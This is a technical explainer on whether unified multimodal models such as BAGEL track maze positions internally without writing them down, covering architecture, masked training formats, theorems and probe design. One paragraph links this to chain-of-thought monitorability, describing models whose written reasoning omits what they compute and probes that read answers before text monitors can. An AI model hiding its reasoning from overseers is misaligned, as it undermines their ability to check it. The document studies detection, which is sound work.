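# Implicit World Representations in Unified Multimodal Models on Simple Maze Tasks, and How to Detect Them

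## Background: unified models, hidden states and world models

A unified multimodal model is an AI model that takes in text and images and can produce both. When asked for a route through a pictured maze, it can record its progress by writing down the coordinates of each cell it reaches, or by redrawing the maze after each move with the marker in its new place. It can also list only the moves and still reach the exit, in which case other evidence is needed to tell whether it keeps track of where it is.

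Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, examined the internal activity of BAGEL, an open-source unified model from ByteDance. They could read the current cell of a 5×5 maze from this activity even though the model had neither written nor drawn it. They call this part of their analysis "intriguing but preliminary". The importance of the finding depends on how these models compute and on what one means by a world model.

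### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, each layer has two parts. Self-attention updates each token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens (in text, only the earlier ones), and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token after one layer is called a *hidden state*. DeepSeek's unified model Janus-Pro-7B has 30 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Chen, Wu and colleagues, *Janus-Pro*, 2025), so its hidden states for a single token contain about 123,000 numbers in total.

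The model uses the final hidden state of the latest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is how it writes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning before its answer. A reader sees only the tokens, but when the model computes later tokens, it can also use the hidden states of earlier ones through self-attention. It could therefore carry a position in the maze from one step of its solution to the next without writing that position in the text.

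### How BAGEL reads and produces images

In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built BAGEL from the publicly available language model Qwen2.5 and trained it further on trillions of tokens of text, images, video and web pages. The network has 28 layers and 14 billion parameters (weights learned in training), of which 7 billion are active for any one token.

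The two figures differ because Deng and colleagues duplicated every trainable weight of the language model to obtain a second, full-size set. The original set, the *understanding expert*, processes text and the tokens of images that the model reads. The duplicate, the *generation expert*, processes only the tokens used to produce images. A token's type alone determines which expert processes it. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) adds that each expert has its own feed-forward networks and its own projections, the weights that help determine which tokens a token draws information from and what information it supplies to others. The experts share the attention operation, which runs over the whole sequence at every layer, so text tokens can take in information from image tokens and vice versa.

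Deng and colleagues chose this design after comparing three versions of a smaller model, built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version used a single set of weights for everything, one duplicated only the feed-forward networks, and one duplicated all the weights. All three used the same amount of computation. Full duplication gave the lowest error in image generation, where the gap was widest, and generally in understanding too, though that error curve was noisier. They infer that generation and understanding may pull the weights in different directions during training, at least at that size.

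When BAGEL reasons about a maze in writing, its chain of thought consists of text tokens, so the understanding expert computes all of the hidden states for it, and the generation expert computes none. Training on image generation may still have shaped those hidden states. Image tokens attend to text tokens, so errors in a generated image can change the weights that process text during training.

Images enter BAGEL by two paths. On the *understanding path*, an encoder called SigLIP2 cuts an image of up to 980×980 pixels into patches and turns each patch into a token. A small two-layer network then converts the tokens to the width of the language model's hidden states. On the *generation path*, a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images and expands them again, reduces the image to a grid of numbers with one eighth of the original height and width. Each two-by-two block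 of the grid becomes one token, which covers 16×16 pixels of the image. BAGEL takes this VAE unchanged from the image generator FLUX. According to *G2TR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the encoder's tokens carry the high-level content needed for recognition and reasoning, while the VAE's tokens preserve the appearance and detail needed to produce a picture.

BAGEL writes text one token at a time but produces an image by a different procedure, *flow matching*. In training, one takes the compressed form of a real image, *x*₁, and some random noise, *x*₀, and mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

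*x*ₜ = *t* *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) *x*₀

The generation expert receives the mixture and learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until *t* reaches 1. The VAE then decodes the result into pixels. Each prediction also depends on the preceding text and images.

The model can then use a finished picture in further reasoning. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how BAGEL encodes its own drawing again through both paths and adds both sets of tokens to the context before it answers. Input images can also be encoded through both paths. To hide part of an input image from BAGEL's answer, *How and What to Imagine?* (Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues, 2026) had to mask the region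 in both, because the answer could otherwise draw on the unmasked path. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two paths affect behaviour equally.

Other unified models arrange this differently. Chameleon uses one tokenizer to read and produce images, and turns a 512×512 image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 (*MoMa*, 2024). Janus-Pro reads images through a SigLIP encoder but produces them as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, using the same transformer weights for both. Show-o2 (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) uses a single VAE-based representation with both high-level and low-level features for both tasks, and has separate output modules for text and images. BAGEL's hidden states depend on its particular arrangement, so a result about them may not carry over to the other models.

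### What counts as a world model

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on a definition of "world model". Their definition extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a situation that changes in response to actions, by allowing the same situation to be observed in several ways.

The world has a set of possible states *s* and a set of possible actions *a*. A transition rule *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. An observation function *e* turns a state into something perceptible, *o* = *e*(*s*), and a parameter φ selects the view. In a maze, the state consists of the walls and the current cell, and the actions are steps to neighbouring cells. Under the transition rule, a step succeeds unless a wall is in the way. A picture of the maze from above is one observation of this state. The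 words "row 2, column 3" are another, but they contain much less information because they leave out the walls.

The word "hidden" has two meanings here. Wu and colleagues describe the world state *s*, in this case the state of the maze, as typically hidden because an observer has access only to views of it. A hidden state in the sense used above is a vector inside the network. The claim about BAGEL is that this vector carries information about the state of the maze.

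By this definition, a world model has two capabilities. In *reconstruction*, the model forms an internal estimate ŝ of the world state from a few views and can use it to generate a view it has not seen. In one of Wu and colleagues' test tasks, for example, the model is given a stack of cubes from three angles and must answer a question about a fourth. In *simulation*, the model predicts the next state from ŝ and an action. Simulation tasks include mazes and working out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper.

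Current generative models have no labelled component that holds ŝ, so Wu and colleagues express both capabilities in terms of output, as the probability that the model assigns to a new view given the earlier ones, or to the next observation given the observations and actions so far. This works well for a model that writes or draws its observations, because one can compare them with the truth. It cannot be applied to a model that produces no observations, which leaves only the hidden states to examine.

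### Implicit, verbal and visual world modelling

Wu and colleagues represent a chain of thought as a series of pairs, (*r*₁, *o*₁), (*r*₂, *o*₂) and so on up to the answer. Each *r* is a step of reasoning, usually in text, and each *o* is an observation of the world state that the model generates at that step. The form of *o* determines the kind of world modelling.

Suppose the marker stands at (2, 3) and the next move is to the right. In *verbal world modelling*, the model writes the move and then the new state in text, such as (2, 4). In *visual world modelling*, it writes the move and then generates an image of the maze with the marker one cell to the right. In *implicit world modelling*, it writes the move and goes straight to the next move, so *o* is empty. Wu and colleagues took the idea for this last category from a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues. That study found representations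 of the board inside a model trained on a board game, although no one had taught the model to form them.

Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the border between implicit and verbal world modelling is blurred. A reasoning step often describes part of the situation. "Go up at the dead end" contains no coordinates but indicates a good deal about where the marker is. They count a chain of thought as verbal world modelling only if it states the world state explicitly, for instance as coordinates or a matrix of symbols. Reasoning steps need not match moves one for one, since a model may try a branch and back out of it.

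According to a theorem in the same paper, a model's answers diverge from ideal ones by at most the sum of the errors in its reasoning steps and the errors in its observations. A model that leaves the state unwritten produces no observations, so it makes no observation errors, such as writing a wrong coordinate or drawing the marker in the wrong cell. However, its reasoning steps become harder to learn, because each must depend on a world state that is not written explicitly in the earlier tokens.

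A second theorem shows that explicit observations reduce uncertainty about the next reasoning step by no more than the information they carry about the world states, and by no more than the step requires. In a maze the reduction can be zero, because if the text names every move, the opening picture and the moves together already determine the current cell. Writing the cell down then adds no information in the mathematical sense, though the model no longer has to recompute it. Consistent with this, BAGEL solved mazes slightly better after training with implicit world modelling than with either of the other two formats, whereas generated pictures helped a great deal on paper folding. But accuracy alone cannot show whether BAGEL updates its position move by move or finds the right moves some other way, such as by working out the whole route from the picture at the start.

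Detection matters beyond mazes because people who oversee AI systems rely on reading chains of thought, and these are incomplete when a model tracks its situation without writing it down. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for such oversight, the first being that a model needs its chain of thought for complex reasoning. They think this condition is weakening, partly because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do far more tasks with no chain of thought. Hidden states can sometimes supply the missing information. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, on two large language models. The probes detected the final answer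 well before a monitor reading the text could, especially on easy questions. Mazes are much simpler, but they are useful for testing such methods because the true position is known at every step, so anyone can check a probe's output against it.

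## Setting a maze task in which positions are never written down

Testing whether a model tracks its position without writing it down requires solutions that discuss every move but never name the cell where the move ends. Wu and colleagues made these by producing ordinary solutions with coordinates and then masking the coordinates.

### The mazes

Wu and colleagues used the open-source library maze-dataset to generate mazes, all 5×5 cells, with 8,448 for training and 480 for testing. Each question consists of a picture of the maze and an instruction to return the route as a list of waypoints in pixel coordinates. A red dot marks the start and a blue X marks the goal. They produced the reasoning for each maze from rule-based templates, then rewrote it to read more naturally.

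In one training maze, the red dot is near the upper left and the blue X is in the lower-left corner. The centres of neighbouring cells are about 82 pixels apart, so dividing a pixel coordinate by 82 gives the cell. Here (2, 1) means column 2, row 1, counting from the top left.

| Step | Pixel coordinates | Cell (column, row) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the red dot | 165, 83 | (2, 1) |
| Right, to a wall | 246, 83 | (3, 1) |
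| Down, to a wall | 246, 246 | (3, 3) |
| Left | 165, 246 | (2, 3) |
| Down | 165, 328 | (2, 4) |
| Left, to the edge of the maze | 83, 328 | (1, 4) |
| Down, to the blue X | 83, 410 | (1, 5) |

The waypoints are the start, the turns and the goal. The route also passes through (3, 2), which the list omits because the route doesn't turn there.

The written reasoning starts with the exits from (2, 1). The edge of the maze is above and a wall is on the left. The way down leads into a small U-shaped dead end, so the solver goes right, into a long corridor. The corridor has no branches until (1, 4), where the solver could go up or down. It goes down because the goal is directly below.

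### One solution in three formats

The visual format contains all of the text, including the coordinates, along with pictures of the maze that show the route so far in blue. The example has only two pictures, one at the fork in (1, 4) and one at the goal, so a model trained on this format does not redraw the maze after every move. For the verbal format, Wu and colleagues removed the pictures. For the implicit format, they also replaced each coordinate in the reasoning with the word "masked" but kept the tags around it.

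A slide in Wu's *World Models and Human-like Reasoning* (2026) shows the example after masking. The solver is at a masked position with the edge of the maze above it, a wall to the right and the way it came to the left. It decides to go down, and a wall stops it at another masked position. A reader with the picture can work out that these positions are (3, 1) and (3, 3). A reader with only the text cannot tell how far down the solver goes, though the text contains some clues, such as the mention of the top edge.

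The verbal format is the visual format without the pictures, and the implicit format is the verbal format without the coordinates, so comparing them in that order isolates the effect of each change fairly well. But the visual format's score reflects pictures and coordinates together, and the experiment has no condition with pictures alone.

In the maze task, Wu and colleagues replaced each coordinate with a placeholder instead of deleting it. In their paper-folding task, they made the implicit format by leaving out the descriptions of the paper's state. The maze placeholder keeps a token at each point where a position belongs. Because the experimenter knows which coordinate each token replaced, they can train a probe on the tokens' hidden states.

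Three details of the format affect what such a probe can show. One is that the placeholder is always the same. During fine-tuning the model learns to write "masked" whether the solver is at (3, 1) or (1, 4), so it can predict that token without knowing the position. Any pressure to represent the position has to come from the text that follows, such as the next choice of direction.

A placeholder can stand for a cell other than the one the solver currently occupies. The reasoning in the example starts by giving the positions of both the red dot and the blue X, and later placeholders often stand for the cell where the solver's next move will end. To represent (3, 3) at the second placeholder on the slide, the model must have worked out where the downward corridor ends.

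The masking applies only to the reasoning. The task still asks for waypoints, so a model trained on the implicit format must write coordinates in its answer. Wu and colleagues describe this training as "providing no explicit coordinate supervision". That is accurate for the masked tokens, but the answers presumably still teach the model to connect places in the picture with coordinates.

### How well BAGEL solves the mazes

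Before fine-tuning, BAGEL solved none of the test mazes. Wu and colleagues also measured 0% for OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, 0.6% for GPT 5.1, 73.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.9% for ByteDance's Seed 1.8. A score of zero is hard to interpret on this task because a model can fail either by not finding the route or by finding it but placing the waypoints badly.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned BAGEL for 4,000 steps on solutions in a given format. The training penalised errors in predicting the next token and, for the visual format, errors in generating the pictures. On their project page, they report 70.6% maze accuracy for BAGEL trained with the visual format. They call the implicit format's lead over the other two "a slight advantage".

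The order of the formats is weak evidence that one is better than another. With 480 test mazes, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two formats could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that removing the coordinates did no visible harm. This is still informative, because one might have expected a model to lose track of its position once it could no longer write it down.

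Other tasks gave a very different result. Visual world modelling clearly beat the text-only formats on three of them:

- In *paper folding*, the task with the punched sheet, BAGEL went from 11.2% before fine-tuning to 39.2% with the visual format.
- In *ball tracking*, a ball bounces off walls and the model must predict which hole it enters. Accuracy rose from 19.4% to 57.6%.
- In *multi-hop manipulation*, the model follows instructions to add, remove or change objects in a scene and then answers a question about the result. Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 66.6%.

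On paper folding, the visual format matched the verbal one with less than a quarter of the training examples. Wu and colleagues did not train a verbal format for ball tracking or multi-hop manipulation, because models struggle to give exact coordinates for objects in these scenes and to calculate with them. For these tasks, they compared the visual format with the implicit one instead.

They attribute the difference to how much a solver must keep track of. A maze requires tracking one pair of small whole numbers. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, requires tracking two pairs, and pictures did not help noticeably there either. A partly unfolded sheet has an outline and several holes of different shapes, which are hard to describe in words.

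The result for mazes may depend on fine-tuning. In *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), BAGEL scored about 5 points below the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mazes when answering directly, but about 21 points above it when generating a picture first.

### Why written positions might add nothing

The two theorems outlined earlier can be stated exactly and applied to the example maze. In both, Wu and colleagues assume that the ideal reasoning is the same in every format and the formats differ only in how they present the state.

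As before, *r*ᵢ is the reasoning at step *i* and *o*ᵢ the observation that follows it. Let *R*ᵢ be everything before step *i*, including the question and the opening picture *o*₀. Wu and colleagues measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the ideal ones and grows as they move apart. Writing *D* for the average divergence, Theorem 1 states that

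*D*(answer) ≤ Σ *D*(*r*ᵢ given *R*ᵢ) + Σ *D*(*o*ᵢ given *R*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ)

The first sum contains the reasoning errors, with the answer counted as the last step, and the second contains the world-modelling errors. The proof starts from the fact that ignoring part of the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between two distributions over whole solutions, reasoning and answer together, is therefore at least as large as the divergence between their answers. The chain rule for KL divergence then splits the divergence over whole solutions into one term per step.

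In the implicit format the second sum disappears, but the first may grow. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a format with a lower limit need not have a lower error.

Theorem 2 concerns the benefit on the other side, namely how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the next reasoning step. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, which one can measure in bits: a choice between two equally likely options has one bit, and a choice among four has two. The mutual information I(*x*; *y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *x* reduces the uncertainty about *y*. If *s*ᵢ is the true state at step *i*, then

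0 ≤ I(*o*₁…*o*ᵢ₋₁; *r*ᵢ | *o*₀, *r*₀…*r*ᵢ₋₁) ≤ min { I(*o*₁…*o*ᵢ₋₁; *s*₁…*s*ᵢ₋₁), I(*r*ᵢ; *s*₀…*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*₀…*r*ᵢ₋₁) }

The middle quantity measures how much the observations help someone who already has the opening picture and the earlier reasoning. The two terms in braces are the limits described earlier. Both follow from the assumption that observations affect the next step only through the states they depict.

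In a maze with 25 cells, naming one cell takes at most about 4.6 bits. If the next step is only a choice among four directions, its uncertainty is at most two bits, so no observation, however detailed, can contribute more than that. A picture of the maze contains far more information, and the model has to generate all of it correctly.

The benefit is exactly zero when each observation fully determines the state and each action has only one possible result (Corollary 1). The proof requires the first condition only for the opening picture, so the result also covers written coordinates, even though they leave out the walls.

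In the example maze, the opening picture shows the start, the goal and every wall, so it determines the initial state. The first move is to go right until a wall, and the picture shows a wall on the right side of (3, 1), so the solver must stop there. The next move is down until a wall, which the picture shows beneath (3, 3), so the solver must stop at (3, 3). Later moves lead through (2, 3) and (2, 4) to (1, 4) in the same way, and each move leaves only one possible position.

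At (1, 4) the solver must choose between up and down. Suppose that ideal solutions go down nine times out of ten and otherwise try the wrong branch first, so the uncertainty about the next step is about 0.47 bits. Writing "(1, 4)" doesn't change this, because the picture and the earlier moves already determine the cell. The corollary thus allows the next step to be uncertain, as long as writing the position doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If some of the walls were missing from the picture, or if the solver sometimes slipped into a different cell, the moves would no longer determine the position and the corollary would not apply.

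### What the theory leaves out

Entropy does not measure the work needed to use information. A chess position determines whether White can force a win, but finding the answer can be hard. Similarly, the picture and the moves determine the current cell, but a model still has to extract it with a limited number of layers and after a limited number of training examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this by adding that the corollary's conclusion holds "given sufficient data and model capacity".

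This qualification is important because the corollary's conditions seem to hold for other tasks too. In paper folding, the input shows the folds and the punched holes, and unfolding a sheet has only one result. In ball tracking, the picture shows the walls, the ball and its direction, and the ball reflects perfectly. The corollary would predict that drawing the state doesn't help in either task, but it helped considerably. Mazes must therefore differ from these tasks in a way the corollary doesn't account for, most likely in how hard the state is to compute and how well the model has learned to compute it.

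Wu and colleagues partly explain this with another theorem, about prior knowledge. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to where they started, so a task is easier to learn when it resembles the original training data. That resemblance can depend on the format. The internet has many videos and pictures of people folding paper but few precise verbal descriptions of what happens to the sheet. For mazes, they note that grid coordinates are a common way to describe positions, so pictures don't have the same advantage.

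If BAGEL does as well in the implicit format as it does with written coordinates, computing the current cell from the picture and the moves may be easy enough for it to do internally. Wu and colleagues propose this hypothesis and trained their probes to test it.

### How much written reasoning a maze needs

Wu and colleagues describe their maze result as consistent with an earlier study, *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mazes with different kinds of written reasoning. This model takes in images but produces only text, and derives from the same family of language models as BAGEL. Without this training, it solved fewer than 10% of 4×4 mazes.

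Du and colleagues compared four formats:

- The *language* format describes the route in words such as "north" and "east".
- The *grounding* format gives the pixel coordinates of each cell along the way, and includes some wrong turns with corrections.
- The *visual* format also draws the route on the image. A separate drawing function adds the lines, since the model cannot generate pictures.
- The *minimal* format has no explanation at all. The model writes only the sequence of cells from start to goal.

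The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 8,000 solutions in each format, using mazes from 4×4 to 6×6. They then trained it for up to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new mazes and receives a reward for valid routes. Earlier studies had often stopped after a few hundred steps or fewer, which can make a format the model learns from quickly look like one it learns more from.

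With this longer training, every format reached 100% on the training mazes. The visual format took about half as many steps as the language format, and the minimal format learned faster still. The minimal format also transferred best to larger mazes. Du and colleagues fine-tuned on mazes up to 6×6, continued with reinforcement learning on 7×7 to 9×9, and tested on 10×10. The minimal format stayed ahead of the visual format, which stopped improving after about 800 steps.

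These results support the view that a model can solve mazes without much written reasoning. They are weaker evidence that it can do so without written positions, because the minimal format consists almost entirely of positions. A model that writes (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2) has its latest position in the text at every step. Du and colleagues call the model's reasoning in this format "implicit" because the explanation is missing. Wu and colleagues use the word differently, for a format with plenty of explanation but no positions until the answer.

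Their language format is a closer match, since it describes the route by directions, and it also reached full accuracy on the training mazes. An additional experiment is closer still. It uses FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a 4×4 grid to reach a gift while avoiding holes. The minimal format here is a list of actions such as "Left" and "Up", with no positions, even in the answer. Du and colleagues turned off the game's random slipping, so each action had one result, as Corollary 1 requires. Training raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 90.33%.

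The two studies are not fully independent, since both come partly from ByteDance and share an author, Youbin Wu. But they use different models, training methods and maze sizes, and in neither did a longer or more visual record of the route raise the final accuracy on mazes. Du and colleagues infer from their results that the model can work with "its own latent spatial representations", but their evidence is accuracy, which cannot show whether their model or BAGEL has such representations.

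## Training a probe to read positions from hidden states

Wu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training probes on the hidden states at the placeholders, an approach they took from Kenneth Li and colleagues' study of a model trained on the board game Othello. A probe is a separate network, and training it does not change BAGEL's weights. If it can predict positions from the hidden states of solutions it was not trained on, those hidden states contain information about those positions.

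### How the probes work

Wu and colleagues ran BAGEL on solutions in the implicit format. They saved the hidden state of each "masked" token after every layer, which gives 28 vectors per token, and labelled each vector with the coordinate that the token had replaced. They trained the probes on 80% of the solutions and validated them on the other 20%.

Wu and colleagues split the data by solution, which matters because the same cell often comes up twice in a row. In the example maze, the solver goes right until it reaches (3, 1), and the next step starts from (3, 1). If one of these placeholders were in the training set and the other in the validation set, a probe could score well just by recognising the maze. The split applies only to the probe, and they do not report whether BAGEL itself had seen the validation solutions during fine-tuning.

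For each layer, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple feed-forward network, with two layers and a hidden width of 4,096. It predicts the column and the row as two separate choices among five. They do not print a formula, but the standard form for a hidden state *h* is:

*z* = σ(*W* *h* + *b*)

*p* = softmax(*U* *z* + *c*) for the column

*q* = softmax(*V* *z* + *d*) for the row

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and *z* is a list of 4,096 numbers. Softmax turns five scores into five probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights *W*, *U* and *V* and the constants *b*, *c* and *d* to reduce the average of the cross-entropy loss:

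loss = −log *p*(true column) − log *q*(true row)

Suppose a placeholder stands for (3, 3), and the probe gives column 3 a probability of 0.8 and row 3 a probability of 0.9. The loss is then 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. A probe that gave every column and row a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 3.22.

This is a large probe. BAGEL's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, so *W* alone has about 14.7 million weights.

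### Results for three versions of BAGEL

Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to BAGEL with random weights, pre-trained BAGEL, and BAGEL fine-tuned on solutions in the implicit format. They plot the accuracy for each layer and describe the curves without giving numbers.

When the model's weights were random, the probes did no better than guessing, which is right 20% of the time if all five values are equally common. A random network's hidden states still retain some information about its input, so this result suggests that even a large MLP cannot extract positions from the hidden states of just any network given the picture and the text.

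The probes beat chance on the pre-trained model, even though this model had solved none of the test mazes. The probe experiment is easier than solving a maze because the masked solutions already contain the right moves, so BAGEL only has to follow the route.

The probes reached near-perfect accuracy on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore made positions much easier to read, even though the training solutions gave coordinates only in the final answers and never indicated which position belonged to which placeholder.

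Wu and colleagues take this result as support for their hypothesis that BAGEL tracks its position internally, but they call the analysis preliminary. Internal tracking would explain why written coordinates did not help only if BAGEL also uses the positions to choose its next move, which a probe cannot show. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), which probes multimodal models for spatial relations, likewise treats a probe as a test of what information a model retains, not of what it uses.

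### Why accuracy changes from layer to layer

In the pre-trained model, accuracy rose from the lower layers to the middle ones and then fell towards the last. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the lower layers capture low-level features and that the final layers are "likely specialized for next-token prediction".

The format of the solutions makes their conjecture plausible. The token after "masked" is always a closing tag, so the model can predict it without knowing the position. Later tokens can take information from the placeholder through self-attention, but each layer's attention uses the previous layer's output. The last layer's output is therefore used only to predict the closing tag, and training does not reward the model for keeping the position there.

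The best layer to probe varies among other models. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probes four layers of a robot-control model and finds that the middle ones are best for reading how the state changes. In the multimodal models that *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* examines, the best layer ranges from the first to layer 14, and accuracy already exceeds 92% at the first layer.

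*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy in BAGEL peaks in the last three layers, at 70 to 74%. Its probe reads spatial information along a single direction in the hidden states, whereas Wu and colleagues used an MLP to read maze coordinates. The probe beat probes along random directions by more than two standard deviations only in the last layer, so the evidence for a late peak is modest. Still, the two results together are a reason not to assume that BAGEL keeps all spatial information in its middle layers. The best layer may depend on the property, the token and the probe.

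Accuracy may also fall when the hidden states still encode the position, but in a form that is harder for this probe to read. Wu and colleagues trained a new probe for each layer, so their curve shows where the position is easiest to read, but not whether different layers encode it in the same way. Applying the probe from one layer to the hidden states of another could test this.

With one probe per layer, choosing the best of 28 validation scores is also likely to overstate accuracy somewhat, because chance affects which layer scores highest. This matters little when the scores are near-perfect, but more when they are only moderately above chance. A maze study could avoid the problem by choosing the layer on a validation set and reporting its accuracy on a third set. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) divides 80 small worlds into 48 for training probes, 16 for choosing their settings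 and 16 for the final evaluation, and does not use the final scores to choose a layer.

### From coordinates to cells and routes

Wu and colleagues report the average of the probe's column and row accuracies. This average is higher, often much higher, than the share of cells for which the probe gets both the column and the row right.

Suppose the probe predicts each coordinate correctly 90% of the time. It then gets the exact cell right 90% of the time if the column and row errors always occur together, and 80% of the time if they never do, because 10% of its predictions have the wrong column and another 10% have the wrong row. If the errors are independent, the exact-cell accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. More generally, if the column and row accuracies average *m*, the exact-cell accuracy lies between 2*m* − 1 and *m* (or between 0 and *m* if *m* is below one half).

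The gap is wider for a whole route. If errors are independent, a probe with 81% accuracy per cell gets all seven waypoints of the example solution right about 23% of the time (0.81⁷). With 99% accuracy per coordinate, it gets them all right about 87% of the time (0.99¹⁴). In practice, errors probably cluster, because a model that represents the wrong position at one turn is likely to do so at the next. The share of fully correct routes would then be higher than these estimates.

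The average is also hard to interpret because each straight move in a maze changes only the column or only the row. Suppose a model's hidden states always lag one waypoint behind, representing (2, 1) when the solver has reached (3, 1), and (3, 1) when it has reached (3, 3). At every step after the start, a probe reading this position would get one coordinate right and the other wrong. Its average accuracy would be 50%, far above chance, but it would never name the right cell. A middling score therefore cannot distinguish a model that represents the exact cell half the time from one that is always a step late. Near-perfect accuracy rules out such a lag, so the problem affects the pre-trained model more than the fine-tuned one.

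Reporting exact-cell accuracy, where chance is 4%, would avoid much of this ambiguity. It can be calculated without a new probe by counting the placeholders where both predictions are right. Reporting the share of routes with no errors would also show how often the position stays readable from start to finish.

### Which token to read

The model may work out the cell at a placeholder because the words before it, "until I reach", are normally followed by a location. High probe accuracy at this token therefore shows that BAGEL represents the position when the text requires a location, but not that it does so continuously. Probes trained on tokens between the placeholders, such as the word "down" or the full stop at the end of a sentence, could test for continuous tracking.

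Probe accuracy can depend considerably on the choice of token. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. They trained probes to predict what each cell contained, using the last three tokens before the model's reasoning and the last three after it. Accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while a separate probe for the next action improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. They suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden states from a broad map towards the immediate decision.

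A low score at one token doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. The layout may still be readable at earlier tokens, where later ones can retrieve it. For this reason, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses separate probes at different tokens. One reads the last token of a question to test whether the model has worked out the answer. Another reads the token that names an entity to test whether the model has retrieved a fact about it.

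A probe can also read several hidden states at once. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does this for one of its models, joining three consecutive vectors because each covers only a short stretch of the model's input. In a maze, this would weaken the evidence that the model itself computes positions, because a probe that receives the hidden states for "right" and "down" could combine the moves even if no single hidden state contained the resulting position.

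### Linear probes and MLPs

The simplest probe has no hidden layer. It computes softmax(*W* *h* + *b*), so each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If this linear probe succeeds, the hidden states represent the property in a form that is very easy to read out. An MLP can find more complicated patterns in the hidden states, but it can also do more of the computation needed to obtain the property. Its success shows that the information is present and can be recovered with a modest amount of further processing.

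Wu and colleagues report results only for an MLP probe, so their experiment doesn't show whether BAGEL represents columns and rows in a simple form. A linear probe on the same hidden states would take little compute to train and would test this directly.

In some models, the MLP's extra layer makes almost no difference. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* reports 48 comparisons on the robot-control model. The linear probe does better in 42 of them, and the MLP never does better by a statistically significant margin. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports only marginal gains from MLPs when reading object positions and scores from models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong.

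Other models show a larger gap between linear and MLP probes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that maintain a high-level and a low-level state while solving mazes. MLPs did about as well as linear probes on the high-level state but up to 17.4 percentage points better on the low-level state, mainly at predicting whether the start and the goal were connected.

Arghal and colleagues found the widest gap. On 11×11 grids, their MLP identified cell contents with 75.7% accuracy and their linear probe with 39.1%. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but their set-up puts a linear probe at a disadvantage. Each probe receives the hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and must predict what that cell contains. A linear probe can only add the contributions of these inputs, so a given hidden state changes the score for "agent"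 by the same amount at every cell, wherever the agent is. The probe would therefore struggle even if the hidden states encoded the agent's column and row linearly. An MLP can learn how the two inputs interact, so some of its lead probably comes from the design of the task. Predicting the column and row directly from the hidden state, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

One can also vary the size of the probe to check how much of the computation it does itself. Arghal and colleagues trained decoders with one, two and four layers to predict the model's next ten actions. They reasoned that if the decoder were solving the navigation problem itself, larger decoders should consistently do better. The two-layer decoder did best overall, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because larger decoders can also do worse by overfitting, and they had only 3,000 trajectories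 for training.

For causal interventions, a linear probe is a better choice than an MLP, even if the MLP is slightly more accurate. The linear probe gives a direction in the hidden states that one can try to change or remove to see how the model's behaviour responds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* points out that an MLP does not define any single such direction.

### What the probe should predict

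Classification treats the five columns as unordered categories, so it makes no assumption about how the model arranges them and can assign probability to both column 1 and column 5. But it counts an error of one column as no better than an error of four. Regression predicts a number instead, so its errors are distances. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses it for simulated pendulums, carts and robot arms, with one probe per state coordinate and errors in physical units. Regression suits such continuous quantities, but it can mislead in a maze. If columns 1 and 5 are equally likely, a regression probe that minimises squared error will predict column 3, even if the marker cannot be there.

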